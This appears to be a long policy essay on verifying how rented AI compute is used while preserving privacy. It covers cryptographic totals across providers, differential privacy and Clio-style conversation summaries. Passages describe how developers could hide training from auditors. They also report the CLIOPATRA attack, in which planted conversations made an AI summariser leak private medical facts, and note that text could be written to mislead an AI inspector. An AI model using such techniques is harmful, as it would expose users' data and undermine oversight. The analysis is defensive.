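Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, mainly because the chips would have to calculate in a fixed order. They think a deployable prototype would take about 36 months. The riskiest part is producing proofs, in the chips' own number format, for the backward pass, the step in training that calculates how to change each weight. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, so it would miss much of what leading developers do.

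Liang and colleagues' method checks the finished model instead of the training run. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Because the model is fixed first, the developer can't prepare it for the test. The proof doesn't cover training, so it takes the same work whether training took a day or a year, but it also doesn't show how much computing the developer used. It would be more useful under a rule that limited what models can do, although a developer could then commit to a weak model and use a stronger one.

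### The records behind the proof

A valid proof shows that A's committed numbers are consistent with each other, but not where they came from. A could make up a million conversations about shoes, commit to them and validly prove that its model answered every one. To check that the conversations came from real shoppers, the verifier would need outside evidence, such as a tap on the data centre's cables or confirmation from the shops.

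The proof doesn't identify the chips either, and no proof about a computation can show that nothing else ran. So A could still train a secret model on 300 of the chips while every proof about the chatbot was valid.

Making proofs also uses chips, which A would have to declare. A could hide training on 100 chips by claiming that they were making proofs. An auditor could check that claim against the number of proofs and the time each should take, but would need an independent measurement of the prover's speed.

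### Five hundred chips at each of two providers

Suppose A rents 500 H100s from each of two unlinked providers. Each provider sees about 7.9 million TPP, for a total of 15.8 million. The November limit of 12 million probably wouldn't apply to that total, because the sites aren't linked. Heim and colleagues want reports in a standard format, combined across providers, to stop developers from splitting their work this way. If a future rule added up A's rentals, someone would have to calculate the total.

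Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Random masks are enough to compute a sum. The two providers agree on a secret random number, say 638,204,517. One adds it to its figure and the other subtracts it. Each keeps only the last nine digits of its result, as on a counter that returns to zero after 999,999,999.

| | True figure | Calculation | Figure sent to the authority |
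|---|---|---|---|
| First provider | 7,912,000 | Add 638,204,517 | 646,116,517 |
| Second provider | 7,912,000 | Subtract 638,204,517 | 369,707,483 |
| Sum, last nine digits | 15,824,000 | | 15,824,000 |

Each figure the authority receives looks random. When the authority adds the figures together, the masks cancel out and only the total is left. With ten providers, every pair would share a mask, so each provider would add or subtract nine masks. If a provider dropped out halfway, its masks wouldn't cancel and the total would be meaningless, so a practical system needs a way to correct the total.

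As with the opioid totals, a provider that learned the sum could subtract its own figure to find the other provider's. So only the authority should receive the sum, or the parties could compute just a yes-or-no comparison of the sum with 12 million. To do that, they break the addition and comparison into a long series of simple logical steps, carry these out on encrypted bits, and decrypt only the last bit, which gives the answer. This is more complicated than masking, but it takes a fraction of a second for two numbers.

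Even a yes lets the first provider infer that A rents more than about 4.1 million TPP from the other, or at least 259 H100s. An authority that could choose its own limits could find the exact total in about 24 questions by asking about 8 million, then 12 million, then 14 million and so on. To prevent this, the rule should fix the limit in advance.

The method hides the inputs but doesn't check them. If the second provider entered 400 chips instead of 500, the masks would hide the false number too. Honest providers could also use different ratings for the same chip. At 15,824 TPP per chip, 758 H100s total just under 12 million, but at 15,832, the figure in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), they total just over it. An official would normally notice the different ratings, but here nobody sees the inputs, so the authority has to publish a list of ratings first. Each provider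 could also attach a zero-knowledge proof that its input comes from rental records that it has committed to and that an auditor can check.

### Pay totals in Boston

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, has used this kind of calculation to measure the gap between men's and women's pay. Companies were willing to commit to equal pay but didn't want anyone else to see their payrolls. Researchers at Boston University built a web page where each employer entered its pay totals by sex, ethnic group and type of job. The employer's browser added a random mask to each total before sending it to the university, and only the council had the key to the masks. Neither the university nor the council could read an employer's figures without the other's help.

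For the council's 2016 report, 69 employers submitted data on about 112,600 employees. Women earned 77 cents for every dollar that men earned. The council got this figure for the city without any employer having to publish its own.

Compute providers would have a stronger reason to lie than the Boston employers did, because those employers took part voluntarily and the results couldn't lead to a penalty for any one company. The study also added up all the employers' figures, whereas a compute authority would need a separate total for each customer, so it would first have to find out which records belong to the same customer.

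In 2015, researchers in Estonia used secure multiparty computation to link about ten million tax records with half a million education records, to see whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate on time. The matching was fairly easy because the tax office and the education ministry used the same national identity numbers.

### Finding the customer they share

Two providers can compare customer lists without showing them to each other. In one common method, they convert each customer's registration number into another number, then scramble that number twice, once with each provider's secret. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result.

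A toy version uses remainders after division by 23. Suppose customer A's number is 4, the first provider's secret is 3 and the second's is 5. The first provider calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18, and sends the 18 to the second. The second calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3. For A's entry on its own list, the second provider calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12, and sends the 12 to the first. The first calculates 12³, which also leaves 3. Both lists now contain a 3, so the providers share a customer.

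With numbers hundreds of digits long, neither provider can work backwards to the other's customers. If the providers exchanged plain hashes, either one could hash every registration number in the country and look for matches, but here it can't do that without the other's secret. A provider could still cheat by adding thousands of companies that aren't its customers to its own list and seeing which ones match. A limit on the length of the lists, or a commitment to the list of billed customers, would make that harder.

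A match alone reveals that A uses both providers, which A may want to hide. The calculation can keep the matches encrypted, add up the TPP for each one and give the authority only the number of customers above 12 million. If the number is zero, nobody learns anything about A. If it is one, the authority can use a legal order to get the customer's name.

Matching is much less reliable when the same owner uses different companies. Suppose A rents the first 500 chips as A Retail and the second 500 as A Logistics. The companies have different registration numbers, and scrambling removes any similarity between them. The providers would have to match the companies' ultimate parent instead, which works only if both had found the parent and recorded it in the same way. An evader could hide the common owner by putting the second company in a friend's name or giving it a shareholder in the Cayman Islands.

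Cryptography cannot identify an owner that neither provider has on file. The November rule's ownership checks are meant to find such owners. According to National Law Review, BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use specialised platforms to search company filings for hidden links. They consider this a good check before a sale but not a way to monitor the buyer afterwards, when ownership may change.

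Providers could also match directors, bank accounts and office addresses. That would catch more shell companies, but also many innocent ones, since one company-formation agent may have hundreds of clients at the same address. It would bring more personal data into the system, too. It is probably best to establish ownership first, with ordinary documents and investigators, and then give every company in a group the same identifier. The global Legal Entity Identifier system, which financial firms already use, records many companies' parents, though it relies heavily on what the companies report and doesn't list every owner.

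### When banks talk to each other

US banks have a much simpler way to share information. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets financial institutions voluntarily tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. A bank must first register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime office, and make sure that the other bank has registered too. It must also keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes. The law protects banks that meet these conditions from being sued for sharing the information or for not telling the customer.

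If compute providers had a similar law, the first provider could call the second and ask whether it knew a company with the same engineers as A Retail. Their staff could discuss details such as a misspelt name, a strange email or a director who seems to know nothing about chips, and might recognise A Logistics even if no identifier matched.

But this would compromise A's privacy. Its provider would be telling a competitor who A is and perhaps how much it rents, and the competitor's sales team could use both facts. The providers would also talk only if someone were suspicious. A company with 500 chips and a genuine chatbot gives neither provider a reason to call, whereas an encrypted comparison can include every large customer every month.

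Singapore limits information sharing between banks more tightly. On COSMIC, a platform its central bank opened in 2024, six large banks can exchange information about a customer only when the customer's behaviour crosses set warning thresholds. Compute providers could similarly share information only about customers whose encrypted total exceeds a threshold. This would protect most customers' privacy but would still miss a shell company that nobody had linked to A.

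### A table with one retailer in it

Authorities may also want to publish how much computing an industry or region uses. Heim and colleagues see such statistics as a way to follow trends in AI development and the gap between those who have large amounts of computing and those who don't. Totals contain no names, but they can still expose a customer. Suppose Malaysia and Ireland published this table in millions of TPP, with the number of customers in brackets:

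| | Retail | Finance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 15.8 (1) | 48.2 (6) | 64.0 (7) |
| Dublin | 31.0 (5) | 27.5 (7) | 58.5 (12) |
| Total | 46.8 (6) | 75.7 (13) | 122.5 (19) |

Anyone who knows that A is the only large retailer in Johor can read off its 1,000 chips. Leaving that cell blank doesn't help, because subtracting Johor's finance figure from its total gives 64.0 − 48.2 = 15.8. If the finance figure is blank too, the retail column still gives 46.8 − 31.0 = 15.8. To hide one customer in this table, the authorities have to remove all four inner figures.

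Requiring a minimum number of customers isn't always enough to hide each one's figure. If one of Dublin's five retailers has 27 million TPP and the second-largest has 2.5 million, the second can subtract its own figure from the city's total of 31.0 million and estimate its rival's size to within 6 per cent. Statistical offices therefore also suppress cells that one or two companies dominate. Regular publication creates another risk. If Johor's total rose from 48.2 million in September to 64.0 million in October, readers could work out what had arrived on the first of the month.

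Differential privacy protects against such subtraction by adding random noise. A parameter, ε (epsilon), sets the strength of the protection. Including or removing A's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. A reader therefore can't be sure whether A's data was included.

The amount of noise depends on the largest contribution one customer can make. If the authority caps each customer's counted contribution at 20 million TPP and sets ε to 1, the standard method adds or subtracts 20 million TPP on average. Johor's total of 64.0 million might then be reported as 41 million or 90 million, which would make the figure useless. For a national total of 4,000 million, the same noise causes an average error of only half a per cent.

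The cap is hard to set for AI computing because a few customers use so much of it. A customer with 100,000 H100s has about 1,580 million TPP. Counting it in full would require about 80 times as much noise, enough to hide most of the other customers in the country, while counting it as 20 million would make the national total far too low. The authority could ask such a customer for permission to publish its figure separately, since the size of the largest clusters is often already public.

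The protection also weakens with each published table. A's 90-day rental would appear in three monthly tables. At ε = 1 for each, the combined factor is e³, or about 20. Publishing one table a year would protect A better and still be enough to follow long-term trends.

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the results of the 2020 census, where each person adds little to most totals. Differential privacy doesn't suit enforcement, because noise averaging 20 million TPP would make it impossible to tell whether A was above a limit of 12 million. The authority would need the exact encrypted comparison for that and should use the noisy figures only for publication.

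## Evidence about the purpose of use

Encrypted totals could show an authority that customer A rents more than 12 million TPP, but not whether A uses the chips to recommend products or write propaganda. The easiest way to check A's stated purpose is to compare it with public records of A's business.

### A form and a company register

In Avellar and Grunewald's version, A would sign an end-use statement that gives its line of business, the work it plans to run and the regions it serves, and acknowledges the prohibited uses. An accredited auditor who knows the country would then check the statement against A's registration, annual reports and accounts and, if they matched, confirm this to BIS on a standard form. A biology laboratory using an unusually large amount of computing, for example, could raise a red flag.

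In A's case, the auditor would find a company that sells chatbots to shops. A 90-day rental costing $4.3 million would be plausible if A had yearly sales of $40 million, but odd if it had sales of $1 million. The check takes little work and reveals almost nothing new about A, because most of the records are already public.

Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate its effectiveness "Low", meaning that a moderately resourced adversary acting alone can defeat it. Of their ten methods, only tracing export paperwork gets the same rating. The main weakness is front companies, which a cheat can set up or, for a better disguise, buy. If a forbidden weapons laboratory bought A, it would get years of accounts, real shops and a working chatbot, and every document the auditor looked up would be genuine. Producing plausible company papers would be easier than the deception alleged in the Super Micro case,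 in which prosecutors say that smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

The check can also be unfair to honest new companies, because a start-up too new to have an annual report may look more suspicious than a front company with a long history.

Avellar and Grunewald would apply the check only to customers above a size threshold, and either where the risk of diversion is low or alongside other methods. They acknowledge that some of the most dangerous uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing. If ten of A's 1,000 chips were enough for such a use, comparing A's rental with its revenue would not reveal it.

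An end-use statement still has legal value, because some US rules depend on what a supplier knows. Americans who help train AI models may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for organisations based in countries under a US arms embargo. BIS warns exporters against "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing their plans. A signed statement makes it harder for a provider to claim ignorance, and if A lied, prosecutors can base a charge on a specific false statement.

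### Summaries of conversations

The conversations themselves are better evidence of what a chatbot is for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system that has an AI model read users' conversations and shows its analysts only summaries of large groups. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps. With A's shoppers, they would work like this:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description, such as "asks whether boots come in a larger size", leaving out private details.
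2. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and groups the conversations that are close together.
3. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, such as "Finding the right shoe size".
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private information.

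Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49 in 2024.

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used a fixed list of categories instead of deriving them from the messages. Software removed personal details, and a model then sorted the messages by topic and by whether they seemed related to paid work. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is meaningless without context.

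Google's system, described in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), adds differential privacy, the guarantee based on measured random noise. A model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a prepared list. Software adds noise to the keyword counts and group sizes, and a model then summarizes each group from its most common keywords without seeing the conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used this system to sort image requests by apparent intent, such as making product images for online shops.

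| Study | Conversations | How well it identified use | Privacy protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million with Claude | 94% accuracy on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, against 5% for guessing | Minimum group sizes and automated checks, with no formal guarantee |
| Chatterji and colleagues | About 1.1 million with ChatGPT, one message from each | Agreement with human labels of 0.83 on paid work and 0.56 on topic | Personal details removed, and no person read the messages |
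| Tucker-Ray and colleagues | 2.1 million with Gemini | No identifiable work role for nearly nine in ten product-image groups | Differential privacy with ε of at most 0.04 |

The people who labelled 149 test messages for OpenAI agreed with each other at 0.66 on whether a message was for paid work and 0.47 on its topic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model agreed more closely with their most common answer. This is partly because a group's most common answer varies less than one person's, but the low agreement among the labellers also suggests that some messages have no clear label.

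A summary could support A's claim that its conversations are mostly about shopping, but it would be poor evidence that all of them are. If Clio's minimum group size were 50 conversations, step 3 would remove a group of 40 that produced fake election comments. Differential privacy has the same limit by design, because the noise that hides any single conversation would also hide a forbidden one.

Larger groups can disappear too. When Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chats, it captured 72 per cent of the topics in an ordinary summary at the weakest privacy setting and 8 per cent at the strictest. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers suspect that the method systematically leaves out some types of conversation, but couldn't tell which. If it leaves out the rare types, a verifier would lose the groups most useful for detecting misuse.

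### Testing the privacy of summaries

Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in Clio's final summaries. Anthropic (2026) has since let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put their own questions to the system. Each group received summaries of about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic published the results.

Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks before publication trying to identify users from the summaries and identified none, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). But they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the summary repeated distinctive wording from the project's software. A's name could leak the same way if its chatbot gave the model the same unusual instructions in every conversation. Anthropic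 plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group substantially.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report a more worrying result from their own copy of Clio. They planted conversations among public chats to make the summaries reveal facts from invented medical chats. With Claude models and 1,000 public chats, they correctly named the patient's illness in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 22 per cent for guesses based only on age, sex and one symptom. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, they still extracted the illness in about 2 per cent of cases, and were right each time.

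Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical against its real system because it publishes the sampling period only after a study, and planted conversations would have to be randomly selected and get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers or their acquaintances could know a study's plans in advance. They don't think the Imperial audit settles the question, because it didn't test an attacker who could plant conversations.

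A compute registry could be easier to attack than Anthropic's study, because anyone can talk to a shop's chatbot and regular inspections might have predictable dates. Any summary of A's conversations that leaves the authority should therefore have a formal privacy guarantee, even if it loses detail. But Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so a shopper who wrote to the chatbot every week would have weaker protection. Liu and colleagues list protecting all of a user's conversations together as an open problem.

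### Who is allowed to read

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can make these summaries because they run the models and receive the text. They can also enforce their own terms. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Anthropic says the version of Clio it uses for research gives employees no access to raw conversations. For safety work it uses a different version, whose results a small number of authorised staff can link to individual accounts. Clio helped the company find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which was hard to detect from any single conversation.

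A company that rents out bare machines doesn't have this access, and its contracts usually don't permit it. Heim and colleagues distinguish such companies from services that sell access to a finished model. If A bought its chatbot's answers from Anthropic instead of renting chips, Anthropic would be much better placed to notice propaganda. But the Anthropic and OpenAI studies leave out business accounts, so their accuracy figures don't show how well summaries would work for a company like A.

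A can read shoppers' conversations if privacy law and its contracts with the shops allow it. It could use a program to summarise them and send the registry a table showing, for example, that 60 per cent were questions about products, 30 per cent about deliveries and 10 per cent about returns. But A could leave the propaganda out of the table. To make this harder, the registry could require A to run an agreed program in a trusted execution environment, and compare the number of conversations with the chips' capacity. If there were too few conversations to account for that capacity, A would have to explain the remaining computing.

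### A program that reads in the sealed room

An inspector program in Cankaya's sealed room could remove the need to trust A's selection. It would read the randomly chosen records and release only a result in a format that both sides had agreed on. The sides could change the rules by changing the program, without installing new hardware.

Cankaya's examples of rules include a list of approved AI systems and a list of banned uses, such as covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping people without approval do chemical, biological or nuclear work. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a banned purpose the hardest violation to detect. In that case, the weights match the commitment and the replay gives the recorded answer, so only the content of the conversation could reveal the violation.

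The two sides might disagree over who may see the inspector program. A would want to check that it didn't search for trade secrets. But if A had a copy, it could rewrite its propaganda until the program accepted it. As a compromise, the verifier could keep the program secret, deposit a commitment to it and disclose the program a year later. Meanwhile, the room would release only one yes or no for each large batch, which limits what even a malicious program could leak. A conversation might also contain text written to mislead the inspector, a weakness that Annamalai and colleagues exploited in Clio's models.

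The program doesn't have to recognise every bad conversation. If one in 1,000 of A's conversations were propaganda and the program recognised half of them, it would have an 80 per cent chance of catching at least one in a random sample of 3,200. But random sampling would almost certainly miss a use that A needed only once.

### Whether anyone can verify purpose privately

One argument that purpose can't be verified privately is that it lies in the user's intention, while the verifier sees only the computation. On this argument, the verifier must either infer the purpose from outside signs, which is unreliable, or read the content, which discloses customer data.

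The claim about intention is right for some uses. The same request for 200 friendly comments about a new harbour could come from a novelist, an advertising agency or a government that plans to pose as local residents. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their categories often concern what the user intended, and that they never directly observe the truth. But A's declaration has little to do with anyone's state of mind. "Retail chatbot" describes a service that shops pay for and put on their websites, and an auditor can check those facts.

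A verifier can gather evidence beyond the computation itself. A power meter gives evidence only about the computation, but an official can also open a shop's website and ask the chatbot for boots. The shops can confirm their contracts with A, and an auditor can trace their payments. None of this requires reading a shopper's messages. It would be good evidence that A runs a retail chatbot, but not that A does nothing else.

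The choice between inferring and reading is also misleading, because a reader still has to infer the purpose. An official who read all 200 harbour comments would not know who had ordered them or why. Removing A's confidentiality would help but wouldn't settle the question. The argument also leaves out reading by a machine that reports only a verdict. That may be private enough for A, which mainly wants to keep its secrets from rivals and officials, but a shopper who doesn't want a government's program to analyse her messages may reasonably disagree.

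The argument does show that no verifier can prove that every user meant well. A law can avoid requiring such proof by regulating things that a verifier can observe.

### Approved models and banned outputs

Commitments and replay can show whether A is following a rule to run only approved models. Checking a rule against certain outputs requires reading the outputs, but not judging motives. Heim and colleagues point out that laws on child sexual abuse material already require compute providers to detect and report it. The November export rule takes a similar approach to purpose, excluding systems that generate text from its exception for recommender systems. An official can use the product to check whether it generates text.

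These rules are easier to verify because they require a simpler check, but they can miss the harm lawmakers had in mind. For example, people can use an approved model to write propaganda. A ban on instructions for growing a dangerous virus would also affect a vaccine laboratory unless it had an exemption. Cankaya's example allows for approved users, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a front company could apply.

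Output rules work worst where the harm comes from deception. Each of the 200 harbour comments may be harmless until someone posts them under 200 false names, which happens on a website outside A's data centre. An inspector program could look for one account that requests hundreds of comments in different voices, but it would need to process all of that account's conversations together. This is more intrusive than taking a random sample of single conversations, which would probably miss the pattern.

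### Weedkiller and wrong accusations

Suppose one of A's shops sells garden supplies. Its customers ask which weedkiller is strongest and whether mixing two products is dangerous. A model prompted to look for harm might label this group of questions "Seeking toxic chemicals".

Anthropic warns researchers about this kind of mistake. Its appendix says that Clio's summaries sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions for writing them favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question requires the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will name one even when there is none. In the original tests, about 3 per cent of conversations didn't clearly fit their group's description, but those tests covered topics, not judgements about behaviour. These mistakes are hard to catch because nobody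 can read the conversations behind a summary. Anthropic advises researchers to allow the answer "nothing notable" and not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is.

If misuse were rare, even a fairly accurate test would flag mostly innocent companies. If ten of 1,000 large customers broke the rules, a program that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others would flag about 59 companies, 50 of them innocent. The authority should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask A for an explanation. It could then ask the shop what it sells, and open conversations only if the answers didn't fit.

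Reading customers' messages can also discourage lawful use. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after the 2013 revelations about US surveillance. Shoppers might likewise stop asking a chatbot about maternity clothes or wigs for cancer patients if they saw a notice that a government program could read their messages. A program that reads only samples in a sealed room may worry people less, but most shoppers would have to trust that the program was limited in this way.

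Companies may also become cautious. A could turn away the garden shop to avoid an investigation, even though the shop had done nothing wrong. The authority could reduce this risk by reading samples only from customers above a high threshold, and by publishing each year how many flags it investigated and how many proved mistaken.
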